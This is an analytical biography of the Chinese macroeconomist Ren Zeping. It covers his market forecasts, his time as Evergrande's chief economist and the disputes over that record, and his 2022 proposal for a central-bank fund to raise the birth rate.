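# Ren Zeping: career and public commentary of a Chinese macroeconomist

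## From government researcher to market forecaster, up to 2017

Ren Zeping (任泽平), born in March 1979, is a Chinese macroeconomist and one of the country's most widely followed economic commentators. He began in a government research centre, moved to the securities industry in 2014, and worked for the property developer China Evergrande from late 2017 to early 2021. He now runs his own commentary business, Zeping Macro (泽平宏观). His reputation goes back to August 2014, when he predicted that Shanghai's main stock index, then at about 2,260, could reach 5,000, which it did within ten months. By October 2026 he had more than 5.56 million followers on the microblogging site Weibo, according to FintecDaily's *任泽平多平台“经济学家”认证被撤，2980元VIP课程仍在卖* (2026).

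### Training and posts

Ren earned a doctorate in economics at Renmin University of China and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Tsinghua University's School of Economics and Management. He went on to work at the Development Research Center (DRC), which advises the State Council, China's cabinet. *REN Zeping* (2019), his speaker biography for the annual Boao Forum for Asia, credits him with helping to draft major policy documents and reform plans, and with hundreds of articles in publications such as the *People's Daily* and the *Economic Research Journal*.

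Accounts of Ren's rank at the DRC differ. The Boao biography lists him as deputy director of the Macroeconomic Research Department, while Bloomberg (2021) calls him a researcher. FintecDaily gives the most specific title, deputy director of a research office (研究室) inside that department, and it is probably right. A profile on the Phoenix news portal, 凤凰网's *任泽平现身美国，股民群里传疯了* (2026), also places him at the office level, and an English translation could easily have dropped the word "office". The two deputy director posts are far apart in rank. In a staff biography of another economist from the Development Research Center of the State Council (2018), office deputy director and office director both fall within the first ten years at the centre, and deputy director-general of a department comes only afterwards. So Ren most likely left as a junior manager, below the rank of a department's second-in-command.

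In 2014 he joined Guotai Junan Securities, a large brokerage, as chief macroeconomic analyst and a managing director of its research institute. He was still there in June 2015, but within the next two and a half years he moved to Founder Securities, where he was chief economist and co-director of the research institute. The Boao biography also lists his early books: *Research on Macroeconomic Structure*, *Real Estate Cycle*, *New Cycle: Macroeconomic Theory and Application*, one on the outlook for the economy, policy and capital markets, and a translation of a study of South Korea's growth.

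### Chief economists and big Vs

In Chinese finance, a chief economist is the senior analyst who publishes a firm's economic forecasts and represents it in public. Chief economists routinely produce research for investors on the economy and investment strategy, according to Caixin Global's *Top Investment Bank CICC to Get New Chief Economist* (2020). They often move between firms. The economist in that article, surnamed Peng, started at the International Monetary Fund, spent four years as chief economist of the investment bank CICC, took the same job at Everbright Securities and was then about to return to CICC. Some chief economists also run departments, such as Xu Gao of Bank of China International, who runs the research department and the sales and trading department, according to Peking University's National School of Development's *XU Gao*.

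Ren's route out of government was not unusual. Li Chao spent years at the central bank before he joined Huatai Securities in 2016 and became its chief macro analyst. The credentials that 李 (2019) presented to an audience in *把握新常态，聚焦新供给* show what counted in the trade: work on official reports, placings in analyst awards, and the highest readership of any brokerage analyst on the news app Toutiao.

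Five years earlier, few analysts would have boasted about readership. The best account of the change is a pseudonymous column, 凤凰网's *从任泽平被取消“经济学家”认证说起* (2026). The columnist says that before 2014, analysts served fund managers, spoke in jargon and avoided the general public. Colleagues mocked the strategist Hong Hao for posting on Weibo all day, which they took as a sign that he had no institutional clients. Ren also wrote for fund managers, but in blunt language that small investors could follow and repeat, such as "5,000 points is not a dream". He gave himself a nickname that means roughly "Ren the bear fighter". Some fund managers disliked his style enough to argue with him at client presentations.

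He was also lucky in his timing, as the columnist stresses. Short video had not yet drawn the public's attention away from Weibo, and WeChat, a messaging app where authors also publish articles through public accounts, was in its best years. The columnist guesses that if Ren had started two years later, he would have had at most half the effect.

This made him what Chinese internet users call a big V, a verified social media user with a very large following. The V is the badge a platform adds after checking the holder's identity. As the *National Business Daily* commentator 易 (2026) points out in *任泽平多平台“经济学家”认证被撤，笼统头衔不该成为无责的信用背书*, "economist" is not a professional qualification in China, and no official body awards it. The word sums up a person's degrees, past jobs and standing in the industry. A reader who sees it beside a verified name may mistake it for a licence, like the one that securities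 advisers must hold.

*New Fortune*, a magazine whose annual ranking matters a great deal to brokerage analysts, shortlisted Ren the first time he entered and placed him first for macroeconomic research in 2015. He also won the two rival awards, the Crystal Ball and the Golden Bull, that year.

### The 5,000-point call

The Shanghai Composite had been in a bear market for years. It ended January 2014 at 2,033, according to the People's Bank of China's *Statistics of Stock Market* (2015). Longport's *Relive the epic "bull market" of 2014-2015* (2024) puts the start of the rally in June, at 2,023.74. On 18 August, with the index at 2,260, Ren forecast that it would reach 5,000, a rise of 121%.

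Two days later, the *China Securities Journal* reporter 朱 (2014) wrote in *国泰君安详解5000点牛市论* that the call had astonished everyone, and described Guotai Junan as the leader of the bulls. Expectations elsewhere were much more modest. In *牛市里的老问题*, a column from the same week, 刘 (2014), the investment director of a life insurer, mentions that many people around the columnist were debating whether the index could get past 2,500.

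Ren's reasoning had more to do with policy than with company profits. He explained it most fully in a later interview, reported in 朱's *且待6000点会师* (2015). Property and related industries made up about half of all fixed investment in China, and the property market had turned down in the second quarter of 2014. Between 2010 and 2013 growth had slowed but was still fairly high, so the authorities had kept policy tight. The sharper slowdown from 2014 forced them to loosen it, so bad economic news was good for shares. Guotai Junan's strategists added, in a report carried in 环球网's *国泰君安:牛市进入第三阶段 沪指目标4600点* (2015), that falling risk-free interest rates had quickly drawn new money into the stock market in the second half of 2014. Hopes for economic reform also contributed to the rally, which Ren called a "reform bull".

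Bloomberg reports that he also said his call was "emboldened by the Party". He was in effect betting that the state wanted higher share prices and could get them. In 2013 the Communist Party leadership had announced that it wanted to revive the equity markets and reduce the economy's reliance on debt. A rising market would help companies raise money by selling shares, and the MacroBusiness commentary *China decrees stock market bubble is go* (2014) argued that the government was the rally's main driver for that reason. The Caixin Global opinion piece *Beware of China's Stock Market Turning into a Mad Bull Again* (2019) recalls that the authorities spoke up for the market in 2015 even as growth slowed and profits weakened.

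Within months, others came to share his view. By December 2014 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences was forecasting that the index would range from 4,000 to 5,000 the following year. But early in January 2015, with the index at about 3,315, two foreign banks, Bank of America and HSBC, predicted a fall, and HSBC expected 3,100 at the end of the year, according to Customs Today's *Chinese stocks to rise 30% this year after 53% growth in 2014* (2015). In April the index reached 4,000, which most brokerages had forecast as its high for the whole of 2015, according to MacroBusiness' *How high does China’s stock rocket go?* (2015).

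In April Ren began to warn that the rally might have gone too far, and in May he said that "the market has gone crazy". Small investors remember his warning, phrased as advice to hikers, to walk slowly because the altitude was high and the wind was strong. The index peaked at 5,166.35 in mid-June and lost almost half its value over the following months.

This sequence gave Ren a reputation for having called both the rise and the fall. Bloomberg counts him among the few who foresaw the boom and the bust. Liu, in *Evergrande’s million-dollar former economist says his counsel fell on deaf ears*, is too generous in crediting him with accurately calling the market's peak and crash. On 5 June 2015, the day the index first closed above 5,000, at 5,023.10, Ren and his colleagues gave the *China Securities Journal* the interview in which he explained his reasoning, and he said the bull market would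 continue. The firm's strategist, Qiao Yongyuan, forecast that the index would rise another 20%, to 6,000. It peaked about a week later, less than 3% above that day's close.

Ren did attach conditions. If growth levelled off in an L shape, the bull market would have a ceiling. If growth recovered in a U shape, no one could say how high shares would go. If reform went backwards and China fell into the middle-income trap, the bear market would return. These scenarios are reasonable, but together they allow for almost any outcome. His timing was also wrong. He was waiting for property data in the second half of the year, and said that reform might fail the year after. Qiao named regulation as the biggest short-term uncertainty and played down the money that investors had borrowed to buy shares.

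The spring warnings were still useful. An investor who heeded them and sold at 4,000 in April missed a further gain of 29% but did far better than one who held on through the crash. But other people gave much the same warning. Standard Chartered, 渣打银行 (2015), told clients in May that a bubble seemed to be forming in mainland shares, which had risen by more than 90% in six months, and added that it was very hard to predict when the bubble would burst. Strategists at Ren's own firm, Guotai Junan, raised their target for the index to 4,600 on 13 April, the same month as his first warning.

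### How much skill the calls show

Ren deserves credit for his August 2014 forecast. He gave a specific number while much of the market was arguing about 2,500, and his explanation, loose policy in a weak economy, fits what happened next fairly well.

It is much harder to infer a general talent for forecasting from this. Neither Bloomberg nor the *China Securities Journal* mentions a deadline for the 5,000 target, and a target without a deadline is easier to hit. When many analysts are guessing, some will also be right by chance. If forty analysts each tossed one coin to decide whether to predict a boom and another to decide whether to predict a bust after it, ten on average would get both right, and the newspapers would write about those ten. Chinese brokerages had many permanent optimists, as the Phoenix columnist remarks, and some permanent optimist is bound to look brilliant in a year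 when the market doubles. The columnist leaves open whether Ren was good or lucky. One boom is too little evidence to say much more, because the rise and the fall were parts of a single episode and do not count as two independent tests.

A long run of dated forecasts with measurable outcomes, including the misses, would help in judging Ren's accuracy. He made two other large claims in these years, and neither is easy to assess.

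In 2015 he predicted that home prices in China's tier-one cities (Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen) would double within a decade, a forecast that Bloomberg says made his name among retail investors. He had given some of his reasons in the June interview. Only 53.7% of Chinese people lived in towns and cities, and he thought the share still had more than ten percentage points to rise. He expected prices to go up in the largest cities while smaller ones sold off their excess homes. He said a lasting recovery needed plentiful money, low mortgage rates and a government willing to let households borrow, and he considered policy favorable. His best-known formula for analyzing property uses the same factors: population in the long term, land in the medium term and finance in the short term. He was not early in predicting a rise, since prices in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen were already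 clearly climbing during 2015, according to a commentary on 看看新闻, which also noted that purchase limits were ineffective in most places and mortgage rates were falling.

Prices have to grow by about 7.2% a year to double in ten years. Whether prices doubled depends on what "within a decade" means. If they only had to reach double at some point, a peak during the boom would be enough, even if they fell later. If they had to be at double in 2025, the forecast is much harder to meet because of the property crisis that began around 2021. The answer may also differ among the four cities and between new and existing homes. Bloomberg's summary doesn't name a price index or give figures for what prices did. It also dates from 2021, so Ren was already drawing on his reputation for this forecast with four years of the decade left. The forecast should not count as correct until someone compares it with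 a price series for each city from 2015 to 2025.

Ren's second claim was that China had entered a "new cycle" of growth. He became known for this thesis in 2017 and named one of his books after it. Growth had slowed every year from 2012, then picked up weakly in the second half of 2016 and reached 6.9% in the first half of 2017. Economists disagreed about whether this was a turning point.

杨 (2017), in *中国经济增长“新周期”辨析*, a research report from the state-owned bank ICBC, was sceptical of the "new cycle". 杨 argued that economists could not simply apply foreign business-cycle theories to an economy at China's stage of development, and that those who spoke of a new cycle had to define it clearly or cause confusion. According to the report, a shrinking supply of labour, rising wages and environmental limits were holding growth down, and new industries were not offsetting enough of the decline in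 old ones to produce a V-shaped rebound. ICBC expected a long flat stretch with some fluctuations.

Zhao Yang, Nomura's chief China economist, reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in an interview with 断层智库. In Zhao's view, major changes such as entry into the World Trade Organization have produced long cycles in China, while shifts in government policy have produced short ones that last a year or so. Zhao considered the upswing that began in early 2016 a short cycle, because policy had set it off and a property recovery had driven it. Nomura forecast growth of 6.8% for 2017, 6.2% for 2018 and 6.0% for 2019. The claim of a "new cycle" cannot be checked as these forecasts can until somebody specifies how long and how strong the upswing must be, which was a fair part of ICBC's objection.

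By then Ren's standing with professional investors had slipped. He kept urging clients to buy after the bull market ended, once in language so coarse that, according to the Phoenix columnist, the authorities reminded analysts to stay professional and not to exaggerate. His position in the *New Fortune* ranking fell steeply after 2016. He still had his public following when he joined Evergrande in December 2017.

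## Chief economist at Evergrande, 2017 to 2021

China Evergrande was close to its peak when Ren arrived. Hui Ka Yan, also known as Xu Jiayin, had founded the company in Guangzhou in 1996 and listed it in Hong Kong in 2009. In 2016 it signed sales contracts worth 373.7 billion yuan, more than any other Chinese developer, and a year later Hui was the richest person in China, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *China Evergrande Group* (2019). Evergrande's annual report for 2017 lists 766 projects, from Heilongjiang in the far north-east to the island of Hainan. The company's market value peaked at HK$414.4 billion on 24 October 2017, weeks before Ren started, as Li Wei notes in *恒大的困境与中国房地产业的良性发展*, a Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business analysis.

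Evergrande had grown by borrowing heavily, building cheaply and selling fast. From 2016 the government tried to reduce corporate debt, which made it harder for developers to get loans, especially from trusts and other non-bank lenders. Property policy was also changing quickly. Bloomberg's *Ex-Evergrande Economist Says Firm Ignored His Warnings Over Debt* reports that some developers set up research arms around this time to keep up with policy and help plan long-term strategy. Ren's experience at the DRC and ability to attract an audience made him an obvious candidate for such work. The Phoenix columnist attributes his departure from the brokerages to his falling position in the analyst rankings.

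### Role and pay

Ren became Evergrande's chief economist and head of the Evergrande Research Institute, which the group set up in January 2018. Chinese media put his salary at 15 million yuan ($2.3 million) a year, and he became known as the country's "best paid economist" (Liao, 2021, *Soochow Securities Poaches China’s ‘Best Paid Economist’ From Evergrande*). Only two of the company's executive directors earned more, according to *Former Evergrande chief economist clarifies why he left* (Global Times, 2021). The 2017 annual report names six executive directors and does not include Ren, so he probably earned more than most of them without having a seat on the board. If he drew that salary throughout his stay, it came to nearly 50 million yuan.

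The institute described its two jobs on the last page of its reports. Inside the group, it advised the leadership on decisions and did research to support the company's growth. Outside, it was supposed to become a leading authority on the economy and financial markets, build links with the public and policymakers, and improve Evergrande's image as a responsible company. Ren's fame clearly helped with the public role, but how much influence he had inside the company was later disputed.

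### What the institute published

Much of the institute's work was about housing and cities. Between mid-2018 and late 2019, Ren's team published rankings of Chinese cities by growth potential, studies of migration, estimates of the housing stock and a survey of house prices around the world. A separate property team under Xia Lei covered taxes, housing policy and the housing systems of Germany, Singapore and Hong Kong.

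In one of these reports, Ren and two of his researchers, 任, 熊 and 白 (2019), disputed a popular claim about a Chinese housing bubble. An article circulating online had valued China's property in 2017 at $65 trillion, more than that of the United States, the European Union and Japan combined. Ren and his colleagues replied that the article had overestimated the amount of housing and had priced rural homes, which are hard to sell, as if they were on the urban market. Both objections are reasonable, but they came from a property developer's research arm disputing an alarming figure about property, so readers had good reason to check its figures against another source.

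The institute's best-known theme outside property was "new infrastructure". Ren and four researchers made the case for it in *我们正站在全球金融危机的边缘* ("We are standing on the edge of a global financial crisis"), dated 13 March 2020. By then, Covid-19 had reached 121 countries. The main American share indexes had fallen by more than 26% in three weeks, and the oil price by about a third.

Ren and his colleagues argued that the pandemic was only the trigger. In their view, the United States and Europe had relied since 2008 on very low interest rates and central-bank bond purchases instead of reform. Cheap money had pushed up share prices and encouraged companies to borrow, sometimes to buy back their own shares. American non-financial companies had $5.7 trillion of bonds outstanding in 2018, up from $2.2 trillion in 2008, and the share rated BBB, the lowest investment grade, had risen from 36.4% to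 47.4%. If such companies could not refinance, they would default. Banks and funds would then have to sell assets to raise cash, pushing prices down further and forcing more sales, until some institutions failed and the damage spread to the rest of the economy. Ren and his colleagues also discuss inequality, populism and trade protection in the report, and they call the episode a possible general reckoning.

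The report offers two scenarios. In the optimistic one, fewer than 200,000 people would catch the virus and world growth would fall by about half a percentage point. In the pessimistic one, more than 10 million would catch it, more than 100,000 would die, growth would fall by two to three points and a world economic crisis might follow. The pandemic passed the pessimistic thresholds for both cases and deaths within months, and world output shrank that year, but the financial collapse did not happen. American shares hit bottom ten days after the report's date, and the S&P 500 was back at a record by August, after the Federal Reserve had cut rates to near zero and bought bonds on a huge scale. Ren had blamed this kind of policy for the underlying problems. He underestimated how well it would work in the short run, though he may still be right about its long-run harm.

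### "New infrastructure"

The report recommends that China rely mainly on government spending and tax cuts, with monetary policy in support. It proposes a budget deficit above 3% of GDP and an increase in the quota for local governments' special-purpose bonds, which fund public projects, from 2.15 trillion yuan to 3.5 trillion. The proposal was modelled on the moderate programme that followed the Asian financial crisis of 1998, when the government issued about 900 billion yuan of construction bonds over seven years. Ren wanted to avoid a repeat of the four-trillion-yuan stimulus of 2008, which he associated with waste and "ghost towns".

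The programme's core definition lists AI and data centres, along with 5G mobile networks and the internet, as infrastructure that would support Chinese prosperity for the next twenty years. The longer list adds ultra-high-voltage power lines, the industrial internet, smart cities, intercity railways and charging points for electric cars. It also includes education, healthcare and social security, which is a very broad use of the word "infrastructure". The report is not an early AI strategy, since it gives AI no separate budget or technical discussion. Ren did not invent the phrase "new infrastructure", which China's leaders had already used for AI and the industrial internet at their annual economic conference in December 2018.

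Ren's more distinctive proposals were about where to build and who should pay. He forecast that China would gain 200 million urban residents by 2030, 80% of them in 19 clusters of cities. He therefore wanted to build ahead of demand and loosen limits on local government debt in places that were gaining people, and to hold back in places that were losing them. He argued that private companies should be able to invest on equal terms, and pointed out that Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent were already spending heavily in these fields. He also asked for "soft" infrastructure, including a law to protect whistle-blowers, more open public information and stronger intellectual property rights, which was fairly bold for a company economist in China in March 2020.

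### The move to Soochow Securities

On 19 March 2021 Soochow Securities, a brokerage based in Suzhou, confirmed that Ren had joined as chief economist. He replaced Chen Li, who became the firm's global chief strategy officer. Neither side disclosed Ren's pay. Ren thanked Hui in a social media post the same day, Bloomberg reported.

Ren left before Evergrande missed two deadlines for interest payments on its dollar bonds in September 2021. Regulators had cracked down on excessive borrowing by developers in 2020, and the company was running short of cash by the end of that year. More than $148 million of further interest was due on 11 October 2021, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, and investors did not expect to receive it.

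### The October 2021 statement

By then people on Chinese social media were accusing Ren of taking part in the decisions that ruined the company. He answered on WeChat on 11 October, the day the new payments were due.

Ren wrote that soon after joining, he found that Evergrande's debt ratio (total liabilities divided by total assets) had risen sharply to 86.25%, while the company still planned to expand into new industries on a large scale. He told several of the most senior executives face to face that they should cut debt, and he opposed diversification. Executives then criticised him at length in a management meeting, saying he was "lacking ambition" and did not understand the company's strategy. In a passage that Liu translates, he added that many employees knew about this and that it was a heavy blow to someone new to the company.

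He said he had tried again several months later, in an internal report. In it, he warned that reducing financial risk would be the government's first priority for the next three years and that no company should bet on a change of policy. He also said he spent most of his time in Beijing, far from the headquarters in Shenzhen, and had no part in key decisions. He proposed leaving in the second half of 2020, when he saw how determined the government was to regulate property. He rejected the idea that Evergrande could blame the wider economy for its debts.

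Ren also denied a rumour that in 2018 he had predicted that home prices in major cities would triple within ten years. His known forecast, from 2015, was that prices in the four largest cities would double, and the rumour may be a garbled version of it.

Neither Ren nor Evergrande answered Bloomberg's requests for comment, and Evergrande's spokespeople did not respond to the post. Evergrande's silence does little to confirm Ren's story, because the company was about to default and had more urgent problems.

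At the end of June 2021 Evergrande reported liabilities of 1.97 trillion yuan and assets of 2.38 trillion, a debt ratio of 82.8%. By that measure, the company was slightly less indebted than when Ren warned about its debt. But its assets exceeded its liabilities by only about 0.41 trillion yuan, so a 17% fall in their value would have eliminated the difference. Evergrande also had to repay 240 billion yuan of interest-bearing debt within a year, and the debt ratio doesn't show whether a company can raise the cash to do that.

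The reported figure was probably too low as well. Chinese developers sell many flats before finishing them, and the buyers' money counts as a liability until handover. A developer that books the sale early removes the liability, records a profit and lowers its debt ratio. Investigators later found that Evergrande had inflated its revenue by roughly $80 billion in 2019 and 2020, partly by booking sales early (Oelofse, 2026, *Evergrande founder Hui Ka Yan sentenced to life in prison*).

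### How far to believe him

Ren published his account when his reputation depended on it, but his central claim, that he advised cutting debt and lost the argument, is plausible.

Evergrande was diversifying and spending heavily before Ren joined. It expanded into bottled water, infant formula, grain and cooking oil from 2013, lost about 4 billion yuan on them by May 2015, and sold the business in 2016. In November 2015 it paid HK$12.5 billion for a Hong Kong office tower, well above the market price, which JPMorgan's analysts criticised as immature management of capital. Its theme park and electric car ventures both date from 2017. Li blames the crisis on a business model that Evergrande had from its founding. Hui seems to have been the driving force. Wang Jing's *许家印四部曲之①* (2023), a profile in the magazine Caixin, describes Hui as insisting on expanding every line of business, partly because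 each one opened new ways to raise money. An economist who objected to diversification would therefore have been objecting to part of how the company financed itself, so a hostile reception would be unsurprising.

The warning took no special insight, and a chief economist who never raised the subject would have been negligent. In March 2019 Evergrande's main mainland subsidiary, 恒大地产, put its high debt ratio first among the major risks in its report for bondholders, *公司债券年度报告（2018 年）* (2019). The report acknowledged that the subsidiary could have trouble repaying its debts if it lost access to finance or the economy worsened.

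The institute's published work from the time offers little support for Ren's account. A July 2019 report from 恒大研究院 (2019) does discuss debt, but only that of households. It found that household debt, relative to the size of the economy, rose by 5.6 percentage points a year when the government eased mortgage rules in 2008 and 2009, and by 4.4 points a year during the easing of 2014 to 2016, against an average of 3.4. The institute's March 2019 report on property tax lists an August 2018 study of property financing, but the study's title alone doesn't show that it contained a warning. The March 2020 report describes American companies that borrow too much and may be unable to refinance. That description fits Evergrande well, but the report does not discuss the debts of Chinese developers. Ren did call property the hardest bubble to deal with, and asked for reform to keep the financial system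 stable, but that was in April 2021, the month after he left.

This gap shouldn't count heavily against him. Few companies would let their chief economist publish a warning about their own solvency, and Ren says he gave his warnings in private. He also said many employees knew about the meeting, a risky claim to invent when thousands of angry colleagues were reading. The dated internal report would be much better evidence than anything he wrote in October 2021.

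His claim to have had no part in key decisions is harder to assess. The institute had a Beijing office, which fits his account of where he worked. It also had one in Shenzhen, at the same street address as Evergrande's headquarters, and part of its stated purpose was to advise the group's leaders. Ren could have advised them without having a vote, and his absence from the board supports this. But he was more than a distant observer, and his name helped make the company look respectable.

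His explanation for leaving also seems somewhat inconsistent. By his own account, he told Evergrande in 2018 that the government was serious about financial risk and would stay serious for three years. Yet he says he proposed leaving in late 2020 because he realised how determined the government was. He had stayed for more than two years after the company, he says, rejected his most important advice. The 2020 crackdown may have made him certain of what he had forecast, or his salary may have made it easy to wait.

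The Sina user 星辰失控者 (2026) claims that Ren urged Hui to buy stakes in the carmakers Nio and XPeng and the battery maker CATL. This would mean Ren advocated diversification, contrary to his own account, but the post cites no source and deserves no weight.

### The collapse and the case against Hui

Evergrande defaulted in 2021 with about $300 billion in liabilities. When its shares resumed trading in August 2023 after a 525-day suspension, they fell 79% in one day, leaving the company worth HK$4.6 billion, about 1% of its peak. A Hong Kong court ordered its liquidation in 2024. The Hong Kong Stock Exchange delisted it on 25 August 2025, according to NPR's *Chinese court sentences founder of property developer Evergrande to life in prison* (2026).

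Hui pleaded guilty in April 2026, and on 20 August the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court sentenced him to life in prison and confiscated all his personal property. Caixin's *China Sentences Evergrande Founder Hui Ka Yan to Life in Prison* (2026) reports that the court convicted him of financial fraud, illegal fundraising and bribery between 2016 and 2021, and fined two of the group's companies a total of 15.82 billion yuan. The next day a court in Guangzhou accepted a bankruptcy case against the main mainland property business. A restructuring specialist interviewed in Chan's *China’s onetime richest man has lost everything* (2026) expects creditors to recover less than 10% of what Evergrande owes them.

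The period of the crimes covers all of Ren's time at the company, but the court's statement, which The Paper published, does not mention him or the institute. According to the statement, courts in Shenzhen also sentenced 56 other people that day, to terms of between 22 months and 18 years. It names only six of them, so it does not by itself rule out that Ren was among the other 50. But no official finding made public by the time of the verdict accuses him of anything, and he was still running his commentary business two months later.

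## The 2022 birth-fund proposal and the Weibo ban

Three months after he defended his record at Evergrande, Ren was in a bigger public argument about how to raise China's birth rate. Births had dropped from 14.6 million in 2019 to 12 million in 2020, and China had allowed couples a third child in May 2021. Ren, by then chief economist at Soochow Securities, wanted the central bank to create 2 trillion yuan (about $314 billion) to help families pay for children. Weibo banned him from posting within five days of his first post on the subject.

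### 8 to 13 January 2022

Ren proposed the fund on Weibo on Saturday 8 January, according to Sixth Tone's *Will $300B in State Maternity Funds Help Boost China's Birth Rate?* (2022). On Monday he published the full case on his WeChat account, titled (in translation) "The solution to low fertility has been found". A short English version by Ren (2022), *China Should Set Up New Financial Fund to Spur Birth Rate*, came out the same day. It relied on an online survey that Soochow had run on 7 January, whose respondents blamed low fertility on the cost of raising children and the price of housing. The fund would pay for cash subsidies, tax breaks, help with buying or renting a home, and nurseries. Ren argued that companies, families and local governments would not have to fund it because the central bank would supply the money.

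The proposal was among Weibo's top searches that day. Ren posted a seven-point defence, and in a livestream that evening he predicted that China would be printing money to encourage births within a few years. Early on Tuesday he published a revised defence, with a poll attached to the WeChat version. International Financial News' *rush to hot search! Economists suggest that "printing money to give birth* reported 36,554 votes for a fund, or 72%. The voters were Ren's own readers, so the result is little guide to national opinion. Caixin's *Economist Says Printing Money Will Produce More Kids* (2022) reported that the main response elsewhere was derision.

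Late on Wednesday 12 January, Weibo stopped Ren from posting to his 3.6 million followers but left his account and most of his old posts in place. By Thursday, both of his essays on the fund had disappeared from WeChat and Weibo, according to Euronews. The state-run *Securities Times*, citing unidentified sources, reported that the ban would last two weeks and applied only to Weibo. *Did Ren Zeping open a Pandora's box?*, a broadcast by Li and Zhang (2022), described his WeChat account as banned too, but Euronews found it still active, with no new posts.

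### The arithmetic

Ren based the 2 trillion yuan figure on rich countries' spending on family benefits, which came to between 2% and 3% of GDP. He put China's GDP at 110 trillion yuan, which gives a range of 2.2 to 3.3 trillion, so he had rounded down the lower figure.

Ren calculated the figure of 50 million extra births separately, according to Chinascope's *Chinese Economist Banned from Weibo Due to Comments on Financing Childbirths*. He assumed that China needed 15 million births a year to keep its population stable and was getting about 10 million, a gap of 5 million a year, or 50 million over ten years.

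This arithmetic does not link the spending to the extra births. The first figure is what other governments spend, and the second is how many more births Ren thought China needed. He did not estimate how many more children people have for each extra yuan they receive. The target was also less ambitious than he suggested. With the same number of women, an increase from 10 million births to 15 million would raise fertility from about 1.1 children per woman to about 1.65. Euronews reports that he expected the plan to lift births above the replacement rate, which is about 2.1.

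Journalists disagreed about whether Ren meant 2 trillion yuan once or every year. His report of 10 January was ambiguous. In the passage translated by China Banking News, the central bank "can print an additional 2 trillion yuan" for 50 million more births over ten years, but the passage does not specify "every year". Euronews took this as a single fund, while Sixth Tone and Time described an annual sum. Ren later clarified on Weibo, as Quartz reported, that the central bank would need to print the money every year. His method also suggests an annual sum, because GDP and family benefits are both yearly amounts.

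The difference is tenfold:

| Reading | Total over ten years | Per birth (150 million births) | Per extra birth (50 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan every year | 20 trillion yuan | about 133,000 yuan | 400,000 yuan |
| 2 trillion yuan once | 2 trillion yuan | about 13,300 yuan | 40,000 yuan |

The following month, YuWa Population Research's *中国生育成本报告* (2022), which lists Ren among its experts, estimated that raising a child to the age of 17 costs a Chinese family 485,000 yuan on average. The yearly version of the fund would have covered about 27% of that for every child born, and the single payment less than 3%.

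Some of the criticism addressed the wrong version of the proposal. Worldcrunch's *China Can't Just Throw Money At Its Fertility Crisis* treated it as a single fund, divided 2 trillion yuan by 50 million extra births, and dismissed the resulting 40,000 yuan per child as almost negligible in a city. Even for a single fund, that figure was too high, because officials cannot tell which births are the extra ones and the fund would have to pay for all 150 million.

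### The 1975 to 1985 generation

Ren wanted to start quickly to reach people born between 1975 and 1985, who were then roughly 36 to 46. He believed that this group still thought more children meant more happiness, whereas people born after 1990 often did not want to marry, let alone have two or three children. He pointed out that the number of couples marrying had fallen every year since 2013, to 8.13 million in 2020, and that China was losing 3 to 4 million women of childbearing age a year. In his view, the three-child policy therefore depended on the older group.

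This makes some sense as a point about third children, but it cannot support a ten-year plan for 50 million births. By the end of the ten years, the youngest women in the group would be about 46. Sun reports in *China's population crisis can be solved only by printing trillions of yuan* that Yi Fuxian, a demographer at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, called it "medically ignorant" to count on women in their forties and fifties. That is a little unfair, since many of the women were still under 40, but Yi also noted that women aged 20 to 29 have between 56% and 65% of China's babies. Any large increase would have to come mostly from younger women, whom Ren had told the government not to count on.

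He retreated from this within a day. In the revised defence, he said the fund was for everyone and that cheaper childcare and education would also raise fertility among people born in the 1990s. He said he had only meant to describe a difference in attitudes between generations.

### The objections and his replies

Inflation was the most common worry. Zhong Huiyong, an economist at Shanghai University of International Business and Economics, told the state-run news site The Paper that birth incentives should come out of the government budget and that Ren's method would cause a sustained rise in prices. *The Beijing News* argued that inflation would make raising children even more expensive. Ren replied that the money would be earmarked, which is a weak answer because earmarking only decides who gets the money first. As the investor Cheng Yu told International Financial News, the shops and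 landlords who receive it from parents can spend it on anything.

He also told The Paper that new money causes inflation if it sits idle or flows into property, but not if it goes into the real economy. By that reasoning, the homebuying subsidies in his own plan would be inflationary.

Ren's argument that the fund would support demand in a weak economy was stronger. New money pushes up prices mainly when businesses cannot produce much more, and Chinese consumer prices rose by only 0.2% in each of 2023 and 2024. Two trillion yuan was also less than 1% of China's broad money supply, which was about 238 trillion yuan at the end of 2021. The first year or two of the fund would therefore probably have done little harm, but creating that much money every year for ten years, whatever the state of the economy, is much harder to defend.

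The *21st Century Business Herald* was more concerned about the precedent, warning in an editorial that having the central bank finance a deficit to pay for births might open a Pandora's box and make the population problem worse. It called for a long effort to make family life easier instead of one strong stimulus. Chinese law also bars the central bank from lending to the government by overdraft or buying bonds directly from it. Ren replied that the pandemic had left the government, companies and families short of money, so printing money was the better choice.

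According to The China Project's *Can $300 billion stop the shrinking of China’s population*, Ren had offered two models for the fund: the redevelopment of shantytowns and a central-bank programme that helps companies cut carbon emissions. Neither is a close match, because in both the central bank lent money to other banks that were supposed to pay it back, whereas parents would not repay a child subsidy.

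Liang Jianzhang, the founder of the travel company Trip.com and an economics professor at Peking University, supported Ren's call for large subsidies. On 9 January he proposed 5 trillion yuan, two and a half times Ren's figure, to include housing help for couples with two or more children. But Sun reports that Liang wanted the money to come from the budget rather than from printing money. This seems the better position, because if paying parents works, it works just as well with money from taxes or bonds, and the government avoids the fight over its central bank.

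The strategist Hong Hao said that a special fund would be useless because experience abroad had proved that printing money has nothing to do with birth rates. Hong cited the United States and Japan, but their central banks mostly bought bonds rather than sending money to parents, so the comparison does not bear on the subsidy itself. Ren argued that cost was the main obstacle to having children, that rich countries spent heavily on families, and that China's mild measures had failed.

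Later evidence partly supports Ren over Hong. *生育补贴政策的激励效应与托底效应* (石, 王, 魏 and colleagues, 2024) reported a field experiment in Hubei province in which subsidies made people significantly more willing to have children, but only above a certain amount. Willingness is easier to raise than births. South Korea increased its birth subsidies in 2024, and its fertility rate rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.80 in 2025, according to Tencent Finance's *梁建章又来“催生”了* (2026). The rise is encouraging, but other things also changed in those years, and 0.80 is still extremely low.

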